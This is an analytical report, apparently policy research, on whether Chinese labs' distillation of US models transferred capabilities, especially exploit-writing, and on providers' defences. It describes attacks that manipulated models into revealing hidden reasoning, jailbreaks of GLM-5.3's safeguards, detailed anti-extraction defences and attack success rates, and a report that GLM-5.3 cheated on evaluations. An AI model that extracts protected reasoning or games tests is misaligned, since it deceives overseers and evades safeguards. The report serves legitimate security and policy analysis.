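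Smaller students lose more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH and 44 points lower on AIME, the harder test. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could capture the same broad set of capabilities.

The gains are also uneven, or "very jagged" in Lambert's words. They can be massive where a lab has no training pipeline of its own for a skill, and much smaller elsewhere. Epoch AI suspects that developers often tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models tend to do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. But a fixed capability such as building exploits is also fairly narrow, so a student model's poor general knowledge is little comfort to a government worried about one kind of attack.

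Another limit is that the student trains on off-policy data, meaning text written by a different model than the one being trained. During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but when it works alone, it predicts from its own, including its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on one token in a thousand, it has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake and almost no chance of writing 10,000. The teacher's traces show how the teacher recovers from its own mistakes, but the student makes different ones.

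Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the student trains on its own attempts. It can also work without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, but the result shows that a strong lab can develop reasoning by itself once it knows the method works.

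Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning for a smaller model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it directly with large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's outputs. DeepSeek concluded that distilling a strong model is the cheaper way to get a good small one, but that surpassing the strongest existing models still requires a powerful base model and large-scale reinforcement learning.

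Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that already happen. Suppose the student solves a task once in 10,000 tries. If it makes 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2%, so training almost never has anything to reinforce. If distillation first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 56%. This saves a lab with few chips many failed attempts. But Epoch AI, following Lambert, expects such labs to need their own training environments and reinforcement learning, because distillation alone is unlikely to produce reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

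### Safeguards pass on poorly

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's protections against misuse. Some caution can carry over, though. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models' outputs became less toxic after training on ChatGPT's answers. But a distiller has a reason to filter refusals out of the training data, since a refusal contains no solution. Many of a hosted model's protections are also filters on the provider's servers, and training on the model's outputs doesn't copy those filters.

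The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both have weak safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison is a little unfair, because a downloaded model doesn't come with a provider's filters, however its developer trained it. The result is therefore better evidence about the risks of publishing weights than about distillation.

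### Do blocked outputs keep dangerous skills from spreading?

If hosted models refuse to write exploits, distillers can't collect exploits from them. This suggests that distillation should pass on general skills much more easily than dangerous ones, and Kimi K3 looked like an example.

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July 2026, between its announcement and the release of its weights. One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets on each, from making the program crash to running an attacker's code. The other test was the 32-step simulated corporate network.

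| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 took over the whole network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in 6 and 7. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its failure to build a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws is a more certain result, because if it could do so for even one flaw in ten, it would have had only about a 1% chance of failing on all of them.

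The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the 76% average for the US models, suggests that distillation could explain K3's results. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so training data from Claude would include plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits. This would explain why K3 matched Western models on ordinary benchmarks but fell behind on exploits. The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have reached through the public service.

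This is plausible, but simpler explanations account for most of the same evidence. K3 also did poorly on FrontierMath, and no provider blocks mathematics, so it may be weaker on the hardest problems of every kind. Moonshot may also have given cybersecurity little attention, since it left the subject out of its own benchmarks for K3. K3 was still better at exploits than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks.

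OpenAI's experiment is a more direct test. Its teacher did only programming and defensive security work, which providers want to allow, and the students still learned to attack the flaws in ExploitBench. The student trained on full traces scored 36%, slightly above K3, though the comparison is rough because the students had a different starting model and possibly a different token limit. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so a filter that blocks only exploits leaves most of that skill available. The digit experiment from 2015 had a similar result, although its student had access to all of the teacher's probabilities.

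### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Zhipu is the strongest apparent counterexample. Anthropic states in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), links this to the development of GLM-5.3 but describes it as an attempt to distil Claude. Anthropic is Zhipu's rival and so isn't a neutral source, but unlike outsiders, it can see the requests sent to its models.

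Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's score (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to produce attack code had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3's scores still call for some caution. In separate evaluations, the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but break its instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

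If Anthropic is right, a distiller picked up cyber skills despite blocking, perhaps because some forbidden outputs got through or because the permitted ones were enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its strongest class of models, Fable and Mythos, so at least one distiller had reached a teacher of that level by August 2026.

But Anthropic's statement doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from US models. *实测GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 光子星球, relays Zhipu's account that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training, with a large amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits exploit writing unusually well because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Chinese security companies also tested the model with Zhipu and,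 according to ChinaTechNews, found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Flaws like these would make good practice tasks. Zhipu's account is still compatible with Anthropic's, because distillation is a form of post-training.

### What would separate the explanations

A developer of a closed model could settle much of this with an experiment. It would take four copies of one open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, and train three of them on the closed model's outputs: one on outputs produced with the safeguards off, one on outputs that pass the safeguards, and one only on outputs from ordinary programming work. The fourth copy would have no teacher. All four would then get the same reinforcement learning on exploits.

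If blocking works, the copy trained with the safeguards off should finish clearly ahead of the others. If permitted work is enough, the copies with a teacher should finish close together and ahead of the one without. If the student's own practice matters most, all four should finish close together. OpenAI's published comparison covers only part of this test, because both of its students learned from permitted work. The result could also depend on how much reinforcement learning follows, so the developer would have to repeat the test with small and large amounts of it.

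Outsiders can run a cheaper test on K3 because its weights are public. They could train it on exploits with reinforcement learning, using no other model's outputs. If K3 soon came close to GLM-5.3, it had lacked this training in July, and the blocked outputs would have mattered little.

For GLM-5.3, the best evidence is probably in the providers' records. Anthropic could report what share of Zhipu's cyber requests its safeguards refused and whether the answers that got through included working exploits. If Zhipu received many working exploits, better filters might slow the next model trained this way. But if it received mostly bug reports and repairs, filters would have to block work that defenders depend on to do the same.

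Until somebody publishes such results, the evidence suggests that blocking removes some useful training data but is a weak barrier for a lab that can do its own reinforcement learning. Whatever held K3 back also did not last long, since K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's newer networks.

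## How much compute and time distillation has saved

Most evidence on how much distillation has occurred comes from the American companies whose models the distillers used. There is less evidence on how much it helped, and much of that comes from small models or anonymous insiders.

### What American companies and agencies report

OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs.

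Later that month Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

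Anthropic's September report gives far larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day, and says Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot made 23 million exchanges in the same months. DeepSeek made 12.1 million in 14 days of July. At that rate, it would have reached its entire February total in about four hours. Zhipu made 3.4 million and the phone maker Xiaomi 400,000, both in under three weeks.

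Some of this traffic had purposes other than collecting answers. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept at least some of those replies for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems, which is closer to engineering work than to distillation.

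Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They also listed the American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

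The White House has specifically accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, to train Kimi K3. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions the claim, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm it. In the ten days of relayed requests that Anthropic describes, Moonshot sent the vast majority to Opus, an older line of models. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's cyber safeguards. Fable came out in June and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so Fable's outputs could only have affected the last stages of K3's training.

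### The Chinese replies, and what outsiders can check

The Chinese embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on distillation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in April. Beijing rejected the agencies' advisory the day after it came out (Associated Press, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

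In private, Chinese officials seem to have argued more about whether distillation is acceptable than about whether it happened. A US official told Reuters that, at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

The exact exchange counts depend on Anthropic's word, because outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. Anthropic says it identified the labs in February from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has a motive to make distillation look important, because it competes with these labs and supports chip controls. It argued in the same post that distillation explains advances that others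 take as proof that the controls don't work. But OpenAI and the US agencies have made similar accusations, so the campaigns very likely took place.

Chinese documents also describe distillation from US models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

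These documents show that distilling American models is common in China, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models, and the published projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes.

Researchers have also looked for traces of distillation in the models. Epoch AI describes a method that compares which words and phrases each model overuses. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give them, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. According to The Stack, researchers from seven institutions have reported other indirect signs of distillation involving Moonshot's models and GLM-5.2. Such evidence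 can suggest which models were trained on another model's outputs, but not how much they improved as a result.

### From exchanges to tokens

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much data was collected, because an exchange can be one line or a long programming session. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, MiniMax's and Moonshot's February totals come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens combined.

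Lambert compares this with Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 that he helped build. Its fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, so the two labs collected about 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo's would be very reasonable, and that the amount could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

The table applies the same assumption to each lab's figures.

| Lab | When | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
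|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | 12.1 million | 120 to 300 billion |
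| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |

The last row is hard to believe as a measure of useful training text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and by this estimate Alibaba collected 10 to 24% as many from one source in three months. Lambert's assumption probably overstates the amount of distinct text in such traffic, because an agent typically sends its whole history again with each request, so the same words count many times. Labs also throw away a lot of what they collect. The agencies' "billions of tokens" for six companies over nearly two years is well below Lambert's range for MiniMax alone, although that phrase may be a loose minimum.

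A distiller may need far less than these amounts. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek's February total comes to as much as 4 billion tokens, about what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the small Qwen models. This comparison somewhat overstates how useful the Claude data was, because DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading and for politically safe rewordings. Lambert expected the data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it doesn't give the numbers.

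Volume is also a crude guide because not all outputs help. According to Lambert, researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Working out which outputs help is a research problem, and a lab that solves it can do more with ten billion tokens than a careless lab can with a hundred billion.

Lambert also describes API access as a way for a lab that can't buy enough chips to get more compute, but the API supplies little compute directly. If Claude uses as many operations per token as Kimi K3, generating 400 billion tokens takes 8 × 10²² FLOP, under 1% of the smaller estimate for K3's training run. Claude may use several times more, but most of the benefit must still come from the quality of the text, which can spare a weaker model many failed attempts.

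### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a lab that learns from a stronger model's outputs needs several times less training compute, but probably not ten times less, to build a model that comes close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI calls this a weak guess, and the evidence is patchy.

Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the scores of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. By this estimate, distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on the MATH competition problems. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the two results differ so much. A saving as large as the one on MATH probably reflects how well the training examples suited the test, and is little guide to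 how much compute a broadly capable model would need.

Epoch AI therefore also looked at models tested more widely. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which at equal size means a sixth of the training compute. Ai2 made other improvements to Olmo 3 besides distillation, and these must account for some of the saving.

OpenAI's "mini" models, the remaining example, plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by their speed. They do only slightly worse on various benchmarks, though they fall further behind on others. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but chat preferences tend to understate differences in ability. An outside lab distilling through an API might save less, because it wouldn't have the teacher's full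 output probabilities, which OpenAI has.

None of this evidence concerns the case that matters most for chip controls, in which a lab trains a very large student on the outputs of a rival's closed model. According to CNAS, measuring that case directly would require training the same Chinese base model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and CNAS expects the training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

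The estimate is also for broad ability. Epoch AI thinks a lab that cares only about specific, narrow capabilities could save much more. A government worried about one kind of cyberattack should therefore expect distillation to save more than it does for a general assistant, provided the distiller can get relevant outputs. Anthropic's September report suggests that the outputs may not even need to be closely related to the capability. In its research, distilling a frontier model helped a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects.

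### From compute to months

Under the catch-up formula for an actor that trains its own model, if distillation divides the compute the actor needs by s, it catches up ln s / ln(GA) years sooner. G is the factor by which the actor's compute grows each year, and A is the factor by which the compute required for a capability falls each year. Epoch AI doesn't say exactly what "several" means, so the table uses s = 3 and s = 6, with G = 2.

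| Compute saving | Time saved if A is 3 | Time saved if A is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 7 months | 4 months |
| Sixfold | 12 months | 7 months |

Four to twelve months is a large saving compared with the total open-weight lag of about three to eight months. The formula leaves out the time needed to collect outputs and train on them, so the real saving is somewhat smaller. The right-hand column may also include some of the benefit twice, since estimates of A near 10 may already reflect the effect of distillation.

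The measured lag alone can't show whether distillation saves a lot of compute or methods simply improve fast. If A were 3, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 15 months to catch up without distillation. If distillation cut the compute required by a factor of three to six, the actor would need 3 to 8 months, which is almost exactly the measured range. But if A were 10, the same actor would catch up in 9 months without distillation.

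### Did distillation narrow the gap?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. In their advisory, the agencies treated the scale of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is critical to China's industrial policy on AI, according to CyberScoop. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed Washington's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

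CNAS infers that distillation is important from the effort labs put into it. The labs are capable companies in a cutthroat market, and CNAS writes that "it would be a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. This shows that the labs gain more than they spend, but they may not spend much. AISI's 100-million-token runs of Opus 4.6 cost $85 each, and at that rate 400 billion tokens would cost $340,000. Those runs were mostly text that the model reread, which is billed at a discount, and newly written text costs far more. Some of the accounts ran on stolen cards, and even at thirty times the $85 rate the full bill would be about $10 million, which a lab could sensibly pay for a modest improvement.

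CNAS also notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and software benchmarks than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This may be because technical skills are easier to distil or, as CNAS acknowledges, because Chinese labs use their limited compute on skills customers will pay for.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its compute to generate the student's own attempts, and another model's text can't replace those. OpenAI's experiment with summaries and full traces fits this view, since even a light round of reinforcement learning added more than full traces did.

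But Lambert made this judgement in February, when the known campaigns were less than a tenth as large as those Anthropic described in September. In the later cases, labs also used the teacher model in reinforcement learning. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge its models' outputs. Alibaba had Claude help develop the environments its models train in. The student model still has to generate its own attempts, but a good teacher can supply much of the rest, including tasks, tests and grading.

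A rough comparison between labs supports Lambert, because the labs with the most detected extraction don't have the best models. MiniMax made about 80% of the exchanges disclosed in February, yet DeepSeek, with under 1%, did more to advance open-weight models that spring. Alibaba later made over six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot has the best open-weight model. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own models, and a lab may have used OpenAI's or Google's instead. A lab can also benefit without extracting anything, by learning from another Chinese lab's distilled model once the weights are public.

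Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects, argues that distillation is mainly a quick fix for a lack of good data, a conclusion its author reached after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs. It says independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are short of such data, while labs inside large companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi depend on distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business.

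That essay appeared before Anthropic's September report, when Anthropic had accused only independent labs. The essay acknowledged that the large companies might be distilling too, and two of them were. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured. These findings remove the main evidence for the distinction between independent labs and large companies. They don't prove that Alibaba needed the data, since a company may take a cheap shortcut it could do without.

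Interconnected also predicts that a complete cut-off would be only a temporary setback. American labs buy examples and expert judgements from specialised data companies, and China could build such an industry without any difficult technology. However, one Chinese team tried local suppliers and found their work poor, so the substitute is not ready yet. Chip controls also aim for a temporary setback. If building a good data industry took a year, a cut-off could delay some labs by longer than the present open-weight lag.

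Part of this disagreement comes from confusing what improves Chinese models with what helps them catch up to American ones. Better methods probably explain most of the improvement in Chinese models since 2024. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, they reduce it by a factor of 9 to 100 over two years, while distillation gives a one-time reduction by a factor of three to six. But American labs benefit from better methods too, so those methods don't necessarily narrow the gap. Distilling a rival's model helps only the lab that is behind, which is why Epoch AI finds it the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute might keep up.

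Washington's claim is therefore more plausible for the gap than for Chinese progress in general. It is still unproven, and it assumes that the gap has narrowed, which Epoch AI's two estimates of the open-weight lag do not show. Distillation may have done more to stop the gap from growing than to close it, at a time when American labs were adding chips much faster.

### Late models at Zhipu and Moonshot

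The closest thing to a natural experiment began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil and the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad. On 26 November, Reuters (via The Business Times) reported that Zhipu was late with its next flagship model and that Moonshot feared longer gaps between its releases.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

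Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that, according to a person familiar with Moonshot, the safeguards had slowed the company's work. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

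The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss its November date. By this account, the safeguards therefore delayed the model by at most one or two months, from November to the end of the year, and the source blamed them only in part. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Zhipu's stopgap release, GLM-5.4. An increase that large could delay a model even without the rule or the safeguards.

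A two-month delay is also much shorter than the four to twelve months expected from losing a several-fold compute saving. By the catch-up formula, it corresponds to needing about 35% more compute if A is 3, or 65% more if A is 10. Distillation may never have saved as much as Epoch AI thinks, or the safeguards may have removed only part of the benefit. The second explanation seems likely, since Zhipu could still use the data it had already collected, and Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The episode therefore shows the effect of making two good teacher models harder to use, which is much smaller than the effect of having no teacher model would be.

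Moonshot's doubled interval, by contrast, is a forecast about chips, and it assumes a complete loss of access to them abroad, which is more than the rule imposes. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents the chips it trains on. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu has already switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

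Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and that chip controls therefore limit it too. But training on the collected text takes fairly little compute. For a model with as many active parameters as K3, one pass through 400 billion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5% of the smaller estimate for K3's training run. A data centre just under the rule's threshold could finish that pass in ten days at 40% of peak speed. The rule will probably slow the training of new base models, and the reinforcement learning that follows distillation, more than it slows this step.

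All of this comes from a few anonymous people. KIberblick, The Business Times and Constantin largely relay the same Reuters report, so they don't confirm one another. Employees of a lab that has missed a deadline also have a reason to blame outside pressure. The safeguards have not stopped Moonshot from making progress. It published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a hundred days after K3's, although it may have collected the training data before its access got worse.

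The next few months will provide better evidence. If GLM-5.5 appears around the new year and does as well as expected, the safeguards hardly set Zhipu back. If Zhipu falls as far behind as Moonshot despite having its own data centre, the loss of good teacher models becomes a more likely cause than the loss of rented chips.

### Why distillation helps more with following than with leading

A distiller can't start until another lab has built a teacher with the capability it wants. The distiller must then collect the teacher's outputs and train on them while the teacher's developer keeps working. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day, which shows how quickly a distiller can change teachers, but also that the old teacher's outputs lost some of their value when the new model came out.

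Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has made two versions of this argument. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his claim that distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models and instead produce similar ones to sell at lower prices. He also expects their abilities to hold up less well as American companies get better at detecting extraction, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly worried that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

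A student model can still surpass its teacher. Lambert notes that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Opus, a larger Anthropic model, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A lab can keep only the teacher's best answers, combine several teachers, and then let the student improve through its own practice. A Chinese lab could in principle overtake a particular American model this way, but to overtake the American labs it would have to do so before they released something better, and they have about ten times as much compute.

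Distillation could indirectly help a lab take the lead. CNAS notes that using American models to generate training data frees the distiller's own chips for other work, and a lab that is already close behind needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to take the lead. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, but doubts that labs with little compute will find new methods faster than rivals with more, because testing a method at scale also takes compute.

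Leading labs can also restrict access to their best models. In September Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, apparently without distilling it.

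## What providers of hosted models can do against distillation

A company that hosts a model can hide part of the output, look for customers who seem to be collecting training data, block some customers, or keep the model to itself. The milder measures let the company keep nearly all its customers but leave distillers a lot to train on. Keeping the model private can stop its distillation, but the company gives up most of the income from it and outsiders cannot use it.

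### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the easiest part of the output to withhold, because customers mostly pay for answers. OpenAI shows only a summary, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). But an agent in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning for the next step, so Anthropic's API sends each trace to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software returns the block with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude.

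The weak point is that a model able to read its old reasoning might also repeat it to the customer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that exploited this, beginning in the first week of July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests attempting this, not all of which necessarily succeeded. OpenAI judged that people linked to Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign.

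In October, Anthropic described three layers of defence against distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main part of the first. When a developer sends a thinking block back, the API checks that it comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, the check covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. Several models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked one, so a distiller can't easily continue a banned account's conversations from another account.

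The second layer is a two-stage classifier that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third penalises repeated attempts, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

OpenAI's defences are similar. GPT-6.2 Astra discards its later reasoning if someone changes an earlier message, and older models with weaker protection can't read a newer model's reasoning. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including anything it sends to an outside tool, since reasoning could leak that way without appearing in the answer.

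### What the reported reductions measure

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from Anthropic that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a reduction of 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured this itself on its own platform, and it can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers became better at hiding, the true reduction would be smaller than the measured one.

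Cutting the rate at which a lab can collect reasoning tokens by 99% rather than 90% could matter a great deal. DeepSeek's July campaign came to an estimated 120 to 300 billion tokens in two weeks. Assuming all of them were reasoning tokens, which overstates the amount, DeepSeek would need two to five days after a 90% cut to collect 4 billion, about what it used to distil R1 into small Qwen models. After a 99% cut, it would need three to seven weeks. That would be a real obstacle, but a patient lab could still collect a useful dataset for one narrow skill.

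OpenAI instead measured how often an attack succeeds. Six AI models acted as the attacker. They saw only what an outside customer would see and changed their approach in response to what the target did.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, defences at release | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

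If attacks on earlier reasoning succeed independently of one another, a distiller now needs an average of 500 attacks for one success, up from about two. That is a large improvement, but it comes from an in-house test with AI attackers, and a lab's engineers might find an attack in a few months that these six models missed. The model and its defences also changed at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help to separate the two effects.

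Neither company's figure measures how much worse a distiller's next model will be. That depends on what the distiller can learn without the traces.

### What a student can learn without the traces

In both companies' own experiments, students trained on summaries did worse than students trained on full traces but still learned a lot. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about hiding traces. They point out that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, although a distiller can keep training. When the team added reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective stopped working. Using only data that is easy to get from current APIs, they matched the reasoning gains from more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defence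 probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

OpenAI found that full traces kept an advantage of 8 to 10 percentage points after reinforcement learning. The results may be compatible, because OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and more could shrink the advantage further. Hidden reasoning may also matter more for long cyber tasks than for the reasoning skills that Javaheri and colleagues studied. An experiment that varied the amount of reinforcement learning on both kinds of task would show which explanation is right.

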